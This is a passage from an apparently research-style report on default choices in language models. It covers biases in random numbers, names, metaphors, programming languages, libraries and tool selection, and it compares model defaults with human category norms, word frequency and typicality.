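A more serious complication is that only the base models saw the two worked examples. Renda and colleagues found that extra examples usually brought a model's distribution closer to the one requested, so the examples may have made Ansari's base models look more even. But when Renda and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B and its tuned descendant Alpaca-7B the same prompts, the tuned model still had the larger error. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, used no examples. They collected 1,500 valid replies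 per model to a request for a number from 0 to 10, and the Llama 3.1 base models were again closer to uniform than any of their tuned versions. Tuning therefore seems to make number choices less even, by an amount that depends on the prompts.

### Endpoints, round numbers and odd numbers

Ansari also examined which numbers gain or lose probability. In the table below, a value of 1 means no preference. The endpoint rows show each endpoint's probability relative to the average for the numbers between them. The next two rows show a group's probability relative to what it would be if all numbers were equally likely. The last row shows the average probability of an odd number relative to that of an even number. Each value is the median over 16 base models or over 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format.

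| Numbers | Base, N = 30 | Tuned, N = 30 | Base, N = 100 | Tuned, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | below 0.0001 | 0.36 | below 0.0001 |
| N | 0.30 | below 0.0001 | 0.41 | below 0.0001 |
| Multiples of 10 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd against even | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 2.09 |

Base models already give the endpoints less than half the probability they give other numbers, and tuned models almost never choose them. Tuned models also strongly avoid round numbers, but base models do not. The evidence on round numbers comes mainly from N = 100, because 10 and 20 are the only multiples of 10 between the endpoints when N = 30.

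The preference for odd numbers is harder to measure. A model that avoids 10, 20 and 30 will choose odd numbers more often even if oddness itself has no effect, and so will a model that nearly always answers 17. Ansari therefore removed the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and each model's top answer before comparing odd with even numbers. Of the 33 tuned combinations, 27 then preferred odd numbers at N = 100, but only 21 did at N = 20 and N = 30, a split that chance could easily produce. All 16 base models also leaned slightly towards odd numbers at N = 100.

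Tuned models also seem to favour primes, but these ranges can't show whether they favour primes or just avoid multiples of 3. After the same exclusions at N = 30, the only odd numbers that aren't prime are 9, 21 and 27, which are all multiples of 3.

### No shared favourite above 10

Models agree closely when the range is short.

| Range | Most common top answer, tuned | Share of tuned combinations | Most common top answer, base | Share of base models |
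|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 7 | 11 of 16 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 15 | 5 of 16 |
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 17 | 6 of 16 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 50 | 4 of 16 |

When N is above 10, no number is the top answer in more than 42% of the tuned combinations. The leading answer's relative position in the range also changes, from 7 at 1–10 (70% of N) to 42 at 1–100 (42% of N). At 1–20, 17 was the top answer in only two of the 33 combinations, although people often describe it as the typical random number for that range.

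Models do not always favor 7. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a random number from 1 to 10, written in curly braces, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B each gave 5 a probability of over 60%. Those models were older and the prompt was different, and either could explain the result.

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) is the largest sampled study for comparison, with 75,600 calls to six models. The calls covered three ranges, seven languages and six temperatures, with 100 calls per model for each combination. The models usually chose 3 or 4 when the range ended at 5, and 5 or 7 when it ended at 10. When it ended at 100, their most common answers were 37, 47 and 73. Ansari's results match well at the two shorter ranges. At 1–100, however, 42 was the top answer in far more of Ansari's 33 combinations than 73 (six), 47 (two) or 37 (one).

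Coronado-Blázquez mentions 42 as the one popular choice that isn't prime, although Ansari writes that the earlier study doesn't report it. Coronado-Blázquez attributes the number's popularity to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the novel in which 42 is the answer to the meaning of life. GPT-4o-mini was one of the models that favoured 42, after 47 and 57.

Ansari's tables show only which numbers models favour in English, but the sampled study also varied the language of the prompt. At the highest temperature, Google's Gemini 2.0 answered 7 to every English request for a number from 1 to 10, but to only 34% of the Japanese requests. Llama 3.1 preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian.

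### Comparison with human choices

The standard study of human number choice is Kubovy and Psotka's *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices* (1976). They asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Of the 1,770 people in this study and three earlier ones, 28.4% chose 7.

Kubovy and Psotka argue that people try to give an answer that seems spontaneous. They conjecture that 0 and 1 seem unsuitable because they are endpoints, and 5 because it is the midpoint, while 2, 4, 6 and 8 form one familiar group and 3, 6 and 9 another, which leaves 7. When they asked for a number in the twenties, 27.7% of 166 people chose 27. When they asked for one in the seventies, only 15.5% of 139 chose 77, which Kubovy and Psotka thought looked too obvious. According to The Ruffian, a newsletter that describes their follow-up experiments, the share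 choosing 7 also fell to about 17% when the range was 6 to 15, and again when the questioner offered 7 as an example. These results are evidence against the idea that people are simply attached to the number 7.

Tuned models partly fit this account. They avoid endpoints far more completely than people do, and they tend to choose odd numbers at N = 100. They don't avoid the midpoint in general, and at 1–5 they usually answer 3, the midpoint. Kubovy and Psotka's explanation doesn't involve round numbers, so Ansari treats the avoidance of round numbers as a trait of tuned models that the cited human studies don't show in people. However, Coronado-Blázquez cites a YouTube channel's poll of 200,000 people in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. The poll was informal and its respondents were self-selected, but it suggests that people may avoid round numbers too.

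Ansari had no human data for the exact ranges in the study, but a survey by the polling company YouGov offers a partial comparison for 1–10. A third of Britons chose 7, and few chose 1, 2, 9 or 10. Models also choose 7 most often, but at a much higher rate. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Microsoft's Phi-4 chose it in roughly 80% of Coronado-Blázquez's calls for that range.

The match is weaker for 1–100. Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group of people for a random number and another for their favourite. The most common random answers were 5, 67 and 69, which tied, while 42 stood out among the favourites. The models' tendency to answer 42 may therefore have more to do with the number's fame than with how people try to be random, though one small survey is weak evidence for this.

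Some human results come from tasks that differ from Ansari's. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014) found in *Not all numbers are equal* that adults prefer small numbers when they generate random sequences from 1 to 10. People producing a sequence can react to their earlier answers, whereas Ansari's models gave only one answer. Kubovy and Psotka asked people for the first number that came to mind, which measures salience. Ansari asked for a random number, and people given that request may reject their first thought.

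### Spellings, prompts and models left out

The calculation is exact only for the spellings that Ansari scored. A model could also write 17 as "1" and "7" where its tokeniser has a single token for 17, and Ansari didn't measure how much probability such spellings hold. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that it can't be zero, because a softmax gives every sequence of tokens some probability. It is probably small, though. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues found in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) that leaving out alternative spellings changed the log-likelihood of a text by no more than 0.5% in most cases. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that the standard spelling's probability is very close to the total. Both results concern text in general, so the error for a particular number could be larger.

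The wording of the prompt makes a larger difference. Huang and Liu asked for "a number between 1 and 30" without the word "random" and let each model write its own lead-in. They counted an answer as complete when a non-digit followed it, and they warn that their scores and Ansari's aren't interchangeable. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79 in their test and 0.98 in Ansari's. Qwen3-8B changed its favourite, giving 17 a probability of 0.957 in Ansari's test but preferring 15 over 17 by 0.53 to 0.47 in Huang and Liu's. Ansari ran only one main wording, so the tables can't show how often this happens.

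Ansari's study covers only numbers and only models with at most 8 billion parameters, and enumeration isn't possible for closed models whose probabilities aren't available. A result in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests the problem may extend beyond numbers. A model asked to flip a coin answered heads in 85% of 200 calls.

Ansari turned reasoning off for the Qwen3 models, although it is on by default. With it on, Qwen3-0.6B began its reply with the token that opens its reasoning 99.97% of the time, so it almost never started with a digit. An exact calculation would then have to cover every possible line of reasoning, which isn't feasible.

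Sampling is the practical alternative here. Coronado-Blázquez tested one reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It considered up to about 40 numbers in a single call and often proposed dice, coin flips or a Python function it couldn't run. In most languages, it still answered 3 most often for 1–5 and 7 for 1–10. The number it chose in its reasoning often differed from the one in its reply, so an investigator has to count the final answers rather than predict them from the reasoning.

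## Measuring defaults in longer answers, code and tool choices

Models also make choices inside longer outputs, such as when they suggest a metaphor, write a program or call an online service. An investigator can extract the choice from each output and count the results, much as in the One-Word Census. Extraction is easy when a program names its libraries in import statements, but harder when the choice is the central idea of a paragraph. Comparing whole texts instead avoids deciding what counts as the answer, but length and layout can then affect the result, as they did in Parikh's pilot.

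### Repetition in open-ended answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared whole texts. They took 37,426 short queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used GPT-4o to pick out the 26,070 that allow many good answers. The main tests used 100 of these, and each of 25 models answered each of the 100 queries 50 times, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

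An embedding model turned each reply into a vector. The researchers then measured the similarity of two replies, with vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, as the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts have a similarity close to 0. In 79% of the combinations of model and query, the model's own replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some replies matched word for word, such as the nine-word motto that two Qwen models gave for a social media page about success and wealth.

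Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of replies to different queries, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Such replies share neither topic nor vocabulary, so any two sensible answers to the same query would look similar by comparison. In the current version of the paper, the researchers call this comparison "not a matched baseline".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a closer comparison from the original replies by pairing those that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. For 50 prompts, they clustered the replies' embeddings and paired replies from different clusters. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 labelled the core idea of 100 replies per prompt, using only the text. The median similarity of the pairs was 0.72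 with clustering and 0.70 with labels.

| Pairs of replies to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Jiang and colleagues' pairs | 81% | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two replies share an idea. A smaller effect remains, since the original pairs pass 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas.

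The 61.2% in that ratio comes from a test of min-p sampling, a decoding method meant to increase variety, although Schaeffer and colleagues note that the figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but they also say that the test had the same set-up as their main one, which averaged the similarities for each query. If the 61.2% is a share of those averages, the ratio compares two different quantities.

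The evidence that models are indistinguishable is also weaker than it first looks, because their replies overlap but still contain information about which model wrote them. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar replies to a query came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 replies drawn at random would come from about 22 models, and that all 50 would come from one model if the models were completely separate.

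### Extracting the idea

Studying defaults requires knowing how often the most common idea appears, which similarity scores don't measure. When Jiang and colleagues plotted replies to a request for a metaphor about time, they saw two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each reply compared time to. Of 2,150 replies from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. Of 750 new replies from 15 other models, 80.5% used a river.

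The reanalysis weakens the general claim about similarity but gives strong evidence for this particular default. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so metaphors about other topics probably have weaker defaults.

Another problem with longer replies is that, unlike one-word answers, they can offer several answers. Of the 750 new replies, 132 listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Of the 617 that gave one metaphor as the answer, 85.1% gave the river.

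Extraction can also fail more often for one prompt than another. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less predictable metaphors across the twelve topics, the most common idea fell from 39% to about 19% of all replies. But the share of replies that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Among the replies it could classify, the fall was smaller, from 48% to about 35%.

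Neither study compares models with humans. People have described time as a river since antiquity, and they might choose that metaphor as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected that most submissions came from language models.

### How automatic raters score varied answers

Jiang and colleagues also examined reward models, which developers use to score replies. If a reward model scores one of several equally good metaphors higher than the others, training on those scores can make that metaphor a default.

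For this test, 25 annotators rated each of 750 replies from 1 to 5, and 25 annotators compared the replies in each of 500 pairs. The researchers correlated the average human ratings with the scores of six reward models, the scores of four language models prompted to act as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the replies. All three kinds of score matched human ratings less well when the replies were of similar quality or when the annotators disagreed.

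Some of this drop would occur even with a good rater. Removing the best and worst replies leaves smaller differences to detect, which lowers the correlation, and an average is less reliable when the individual ratings vary widely. The results show that these scores are a poor guide to small differences in quality, but not that raters favour the most common answer, which would lead more directly to a default.

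### A name chosen at random

Smith's early 2026 essay *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* describes an extreme default in a very short task. Smith told five Claude models to choose a male name at random and return it as JSON. With the simplest prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" in all 100 calls. It did the same in all 111 calls where a new string of 32 random characters came before the request.

Even after 100 identical answers, all other names could have a combined probability of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The JSON format may also have strengthened the default, since Parikh found that JSON made answers less varied.

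The habit was much weaker across the five models. Over all the prompts Smith tried, Marcus made up 23.6% of 18,503 male names, and Amara was the most common female name, at 14.3%.

An explicit request for variety could reduce it. Smith asked the models to imagine names from every culture and period as a uniform distribution and to pick one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this lowered the entropy, or average surprisal, from 3.9 to 3.1 bits, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 9 names instead of 15. Amara rose to 48% of the model's female names.

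This default is arbitrary, because Marcus is no better than any other name as a random choice. In fiction, a name can suit a character's age or country, so a preference may have a reason. Later sections cover overused character names and the lighthouses that recur in models' stories.

### Programming languages and libraries

Huang and Liu point out that the options in practical tasks can differ in usefulness, familiarity and presentation. A model that strongly favors one option may therefore simply be making a good choice.

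*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from the generation of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks from six benchmarks, with no language specified. Every model used Python in at least one of three replies for roughly 90% to 97% of the tasks. This could well be sensible, since Python is concise and widely understood, and many of the tasks were small.

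The researchers therefore added five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform, and collected 100 replies per model for each. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models most often used Python, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often used Java.

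Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best languages for the same projects. In 33 of 40 cases, the model's top recommendation differed from the language it used most. This suggests that a model's default language doesn't follow from what it would recommend. However, the prompts asked only for "initial code", and Python can be a reasonable choice for a prototype.

Libraries present the same difficulty, because a program can identify them from the import statements but can't determine whether the code needed them. The models imported NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. These 192 cases aren't necessarily mistakes, since a reference solution is only one way to complete a task and the prompt told the models to use some external library. The models' preferences were similar when Twist and colleagues relaxed that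 instruction.

When asked for a web server, models used Flask in 88% of replies and the newer FastAPI in 9%. Twist and colleagues treat FastAPI's faster growth in GitHub stars as a sign that models overlook promising alternatives. But stars measure attention, and a library can gain them quickly without being the better choice for a given project.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, studied choices that were closer to arbitrary, in newer systems. They asked four coding agents, two with Claude models and two with GPT models, to extend a small web application. In each of six tasks, the agents could write the code in either of two ways, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. Hidden tests accepted both, and a separate program recorded which one the agent used.

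When the repository had no relevant examples, all four agents shared a default in every task and followed it in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs.

Zhu and colleagues observe that each of these defaults is the most direct way to write the code in Python and Flask. For instance, returning a stored number unchanged is simpler than converting it to text. But existing code almost completely overrode these defaults, so a default measured in an empty repository is a poor guide to how an agent will behave in an established one.

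The location of the existing code mattered too. When three files handling the same kind of data used a given option, the agents adopted it in 96% of runs. They adopted it in 4% of runs when the three files handled a different kind of data and the nearer files used a different option.

In real projects, many code changes involve no visible choice of library. According to *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), only 29.5% of 26,760 code changes submitted by agents imported any library.

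In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent 2,430 open-ended requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in real repositories. The requests didn't name any products. They could extract a choice in 85.3% of runs, and the most common choice was to write custom code. For example, when asked for a way to switch features on and off, the agent built its own system instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, a commercial service.

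Custom code leads partly because it can be an answer in almost any category, while most products belong to only one. It appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. In a follow-up by the same firm, Amplifying, custom code made up 11% to 14% of choices for models with training data up to August 2025. For Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with data up to January 2026, it made up 20.5% and 21.4%.

Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that make developer tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The counts also don't show whether custom code was the better choice. For a small project, a few lines of code may be better than a paid service.

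### Tools with the same function

An agent may have access to several online services that do the same job. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses ten groups of five such services, for tasks like translation and weather forecasting. Each group has 100 requests that any of its services could answer. Every model received each request five times, with the list of services rotated so that each appeared first once.

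They measured bias as the distance from a uniform distribution, as Ansari did for numbers, and calculated it separately for services and list positions. With five options, the maximum is 0.8. A model that always chose the same service would score 0.8 for services and 0 for position. A model that always chose the first service listed would score 0.8 for position and 0 for services, because the rotation puts each service first equally often.

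| Model | Bias towards particular services | Bias towards positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

Blankenstein and colleagues also average the effect of position and the preference for one service into a single score, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 across seven models. This score doesn't separate the two, which matters in practice because shuffling the list evens out the effect of position but not the preference.

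Some of that preference may be reasonable, since the best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the request. But all seven features the researchers measured, including this one, explained less than 40% of the variation. Exposure in training can also create a preference unrelated to quality. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on text dominated by one service's metadata, that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

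As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list the services that could answer a request, then chose one of them at random. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable service, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. Choosing at random also makes sense only if the services are equally good. The benchmark shows that all five can answer the request, but not that they are equally fast or reliable.

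Li, Qiao and Gao avoided this problem in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) by constructing tools whose descriptions differed in only one field. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models tested chose the first on the list in 92% to 100% of trials. This preference was arbitrary because the researchers balanced the order of the tools. Some real systems sort tools by relevance, so the first may be the best.

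The models didn't stick to this default when the request called for a feature that only one tool had. In another test, only one of two email tools had a field for copying a second person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose the first tool on the list in 81% to 100% of trials. When the request mentioned one, all five models chose the tool with the extra field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Hou and Tang's added clues work in a similar way.

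A less relevant detail could still affect the choice of tool. When the suitable tool's address field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", three of the models chose that tool in only 53% to 67% of the trials that required a copy. The new name suggests an ID number, but only this tool could send the copy.

### A checklist for measurement

- Record the exact prompt, output format and sampling settings, and try more than one wording.
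- Decide in advance how to extract the choice and how to count replies that offer several answers or none. Check a sample by hand.
- Report each answer's share of all replies as well as its share of the replies that could be classified.
- When comparing whole texts, measure how similar two replies to the same prompt are when they give different answers. Collect human replies if the claim concerns people.
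- Rotate the order of any listed options, and report the effect of position separately.
- Score whether an output works separately from which option it uses.
- Add a requirement that only one option meets, and check whether the model switches to it.
- Repeat the test where the choice will actually occur, such as in a repository that already contains code.
- Give the number of independent runs and a margin of error, even when every answer is the same.

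## Testing whether frequency or typicality explains the default

The simplest explanation for a default such as "oak" is that the model gives the most common possible answer. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its training text, so a more common word should get a higher probability, other things being equal. Parikh tested this idea on the census answers, using a lexicon that combines word counts from several bodies of text.

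### The most common word

For each category, Parikh looked up the word frequency of every distinct answer that any model gave. The answer with the highest word frequency matched the models' modal answer in only 14 of the 96 categories. Parikh also calculated that if models drew their answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answers would make up 12% of replies on average, but they actually make up 63%.

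Vegetables are a clear example. The lexicon gives word frequencies on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words, so a word one point higher occurs ten times as often.

| Word | Zipf value | Occurrences per million words | Share of census answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potato | 4.11 | 12.9 | 0.5% (4 of 828) |
| Carrot | 3.62 | 4.2 | 92% |

The difference of 0.49 points makes "potato" about three times as common as "carrot". Yet models answered "carrot" about 190 times as often.

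Post-training might exaggerate differences in frequency without changing the order of the words, much as a low temperature does. That could explain why a single answer dominates, but not why the answer is carrot. Potato is three times as frequent, so exaggerating the difference would only increase its lead. "Serendipity" is an even more extreme case, ranking 113th by frequency among the 122 words that models gave when asked to pick any word.

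Within a category, more common words tend to be given as answers more often. The Spearman correlation averages 0.30 and is positive in 82 of 95 categories. But across categories, the modal word's frequency barely predicts its share of the answers, with a correlation of only 0.08. Parikh concludes that frequency affects which answers are available, while something else selects among them.

Models have information about word frequency, so a lack of it doesn't explain why they pick carrot. Some of their neurons encode word frequency, as a later section describes. *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, which compares model predictions with real word counts, rates models as "very good" at ranking words by frequency.

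The census test includes only words that at least one model gave, so the modal answer competes with fewer common words, which favours the frequency explanation. Parikh argues that counting all meanings of a word together also favours this explanation, but it can bias the result either way. If even one model named a saw as a tool, the test would compare "hammer" with every use of "saw", including as the past tense of "see". The figures of 14 categories and 12% may therefore understate the role of frequency. The vegetable example is less affected by this problem because "potato" and "carrot" have few other common meanings.

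The counts also come from general text rather than the training data of the models in the census, and such lexicons are becoming harder to maintain. Speer's *wordfreq* combined many sources to estimate word frequencies in over 40 languages, but Speer has stopped updating it because, as quoted by Slashdot, generative AI "has polluted the data". Newer counts could make the test partly circular, because words that models favour would become more common as people published more model output.

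*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, combining variants such as "United States" and "U.S.A." The United States and France are among the most frequently mentioned. In the census, France was a common answer, along with Japan and Canada, but models named the United States only twice in 820 answers. The one-word limit may have discouraged "United States", although "America" and "USA" would have met it.

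Popularity is a better predictor when the prompt doesn't ask for an example. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.70 between the Wikipedia page views of people, places and other named things and the probability that 22 models give to each name on its own. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo's popularity ratings follow counts in its training data more closely than they follow popularity on Wikipedia. A model can therefore have a good estimate of how well known something is and still not name it as an example.

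### The first answer people give

Another possible explanation is salience. Models learn from human writing, so perhaps they name whatever comes to people's minds first. To test this, Parikh used Battig and Montague's 1969 category-production norms, as updated by Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky in 2004. Participants listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh used only each person's first answer. Twenty of the census categories appear in the norms. The wording differed in six of them, so Parikh asked the 44 models from the earlier panel again with the exact wording of the norms, such as "a precious stone".

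| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer | 69% | 36% |
| Average number of answers with a share above 5% | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Oak, as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Doctor, as an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| United States, as a country | 0.2% | 66% |
| Orange, as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, as a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The exceptions were occupations, where the difference was tiny, and countries. The participants lived in the United States, and most named it. A model has no home country, which may be why its answers follow a different pattern.

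Models also almost never give some answers that many people give first, such as tomato and orange. Botanists class tomato as a fruit, which could explain why models rarely give it as a vegetable. The rarity of orange is harder to explain, because it is a familiar fruit.

Some of the difference could come from pooling, since each person contributes one first answer and each model contributes eight. Parikh therefore counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories where the full distribution of human answers was available. The top answer then made up 75% of the models' answers, compared with 34% of people's. The models' answers were about as varied as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people.

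Models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of these 14 categories. Salience wouldn't explain the other nine even if training exaggerated people's preferences, because exaggeration would leave the top answer unchanged. Models still seem to choose mostly from answers people give, since 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person gave.

The rate for salience (5 out of 14) is higher than the rate for word frequency (14 out of 96), but this doesn't show that salience is the better predictor, because the two tests cover different categories. The salience test also covers only 14 categories, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 61%.

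The norms are also an imperfect match for the models. The participants were American undergraduates around 2004, and they gave the first item of a list rather than a single example. Parikh expects a broader group would give more varied answers, which would widen the gap in concentration. A different group might also have different favourites. Kantner and Lindsay (2014), who collected Canadian norms, point out that category associations vary between cultures. *Category norms with a cross-sectional sample of adults in the United States* has newer data on 70 categories from 246 young, middle-aged and older adults. A comparison with these norms could show how many of the nine mismatches depend on how old the original participants were and when they were tested.

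### Types of dog and other narrow categories

Models and people also disagree about narrower categories. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list examples of 187 everyday concepts, such as types of dog, pasta or drinking glass. Each person received 15 or 16 concepts. Eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters did the same task five times per concept.

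The researchers ranked the examples by availability, a score that rises when more people give an example and when they give it earlier in their lists. The best model, Mistral's Nemo 12B, had the same top example as people for 25% of the concepts, and the worst model did for only 8%. The overlap between the top five examples was at most 24%.

The method of ranking human answers explains only part of the disagreement between models and people. When Pedrotti and colleagues ranked examples by how many people gave them, the top example matched the most available one for 77% of the concepts. Two measures based on the same people therefore gave different top examples for 23% of the concepts, which is much less often than models and people disagree.

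Neither frequency nor salience is enough to explain the models' default dogs. Five of the models placed bulldog among their five most available dogs, but people's top five were labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. The word "bulldog" is also less common in Italian text than "chihuahua" or "dalmatian".

These results may overstate the disagreement. Most of the models had seen much more English than Italian, and all of them are older than the leading models in the census. The comparison also counted the singular and plural forms of a phrase as different, although Pedrotti and colleagues think this affected few answers. Many of the examples were phrases of several words, which can differ in more ways than a single word like "oak".

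### Typicality ratings

A model could also give the example that people consider most typical. *Relationships among goodness-of-example, category norms, and word frequency* (Mervis, Catlin and Rosch, 1976) found that the typical members of a category tend to be the ones people produce most often, so the results on salience are already relevant here. But a member's typicality can differ from how often people produce it, so typicality needs its own test.

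Researchers have mostly tested whether models give higher probabilities to more typical members of a category. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) reports significant correlations with psychologist Eleanor Rosch's 1975 typicality rankings in nearly all categories. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found positive but modest effects. Pedrotti and colleagues give its correlations as 0.24 to 0.41 for sentences such as "football is a sport". They also cite Heyman and Heyman, who asked ChatGPT for typicality ratings and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 with human ratings.

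Such correlations provide little evidence about defaults. They cover whole categories, so a model can score well by ranking robins above penguins. The default depends on how the model chooses among a few good examples, such as carrot, broccoli and potato. The names of typical members are also often common words, so a plain correlation can't separate the effect of typicality from that of frequency.

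A test by Pedrotti and colleagues shows that the choice is harder when several examples are good. For each concept, they took the most and least available human examples, put each into a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y", and checked which sentence had lower surprisal under the model. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, favored the more available example for 73% of the concepts with at most five common human examples but for only 61% of those with more than ten. Its accuracy was also higher when the two examples differed greatly in availability (70%) than when they were close (59%).

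The researchers call this typicality, but their ranking is based on what people listed, so it measures what this report calls salience. The test is also lenient, because it compares the best example with the worst one rather than with the next best.

Parikh's census doesn't include typicality ratings. A direct test would collect ratings for all the answers in each category and count how often the top-rated answer is also the models' default.

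### How often a word appears as an example

Whether a model answers "potato" when asked to name a vegetable may depend on how often writers use the word as an example of a vegetable, which can be called its category-conditional frequency. Measuring how often the word appears overall doesn't test this explanation, because raw frequency also counts mentions in recipes, shopping lists and reports on farming, where writers mostly aren't offering potatoes as an example of a vegetable.

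The psychology paper *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985) considers three possible sources of a category member's typicality: how much the member resembles the rest of its category, how close it comes to an ideal that serves some goal, and its "frequency of instantiation", measured by asking people how often they encountered the member.

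In text, a program can count it by searching for Hearst patterns, which are phrases such as "animals such as cats" that link an example to its category. If $w(x,c)$ is the number of times that example $x$ appears with category $c$ in such phrases, its category-conditional frequency is

$$f(x \mid c) = \frac{w(x,c)}{\sum_{x'} w(x',c)}$$

where the sum covers all examples of the category. *Hearst Patterns Revisited* (2018) uses the counts to detect which words name members of which categories. It also tries pointwise mutual information (PMI), which corrects for how common the words are:

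$$\text{PMI}(x,c) = \log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

PMI is high when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters a lot here, as some invented counts illustrate.

| Word | All occurrences | Occurrences as an example of a vegetable | Share of all vegetable examples | Share of the word's own occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potato | 30,000 | 20 | 20% | 0.07% |
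| Carrot | 10,000 | 60 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Kohlrabi | 200 | 20 | 20% | 10% |

Raw frequency would predict potato, and category-conditional frequency would predict carrot. If $p(x)$ is computed from all of a word's occurrences, PMI would predict kohlrabi, because within one category it ranks words by the last column. Rare words that writers hardly ever use outside the category get the highest scores. So even if a study finds that PMI is a poor predictor, category-conditional frequency may still be a good one.

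Diamond's share rose sharply when Parikh asked for "a precious stone" instead of "a gemstone", which suggests that the category's wording matters. The overall frequency of the word "diamond" is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the change. Category-conditional frequency could explain it if writers mention diamonds more often when discussing precious stones than when discussing gemstones. Nobody seems to have published the counts that would settle this.

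A word's frequency is one of several simple statistics that predict what models write. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) combines it with the probability of short word sequences and the word's similarity in meaning to the preceding text. Except very early in training, the three together explain over half of the variation in the predictions of every model tested. The last two depend on context, as category-conditional frequency does.

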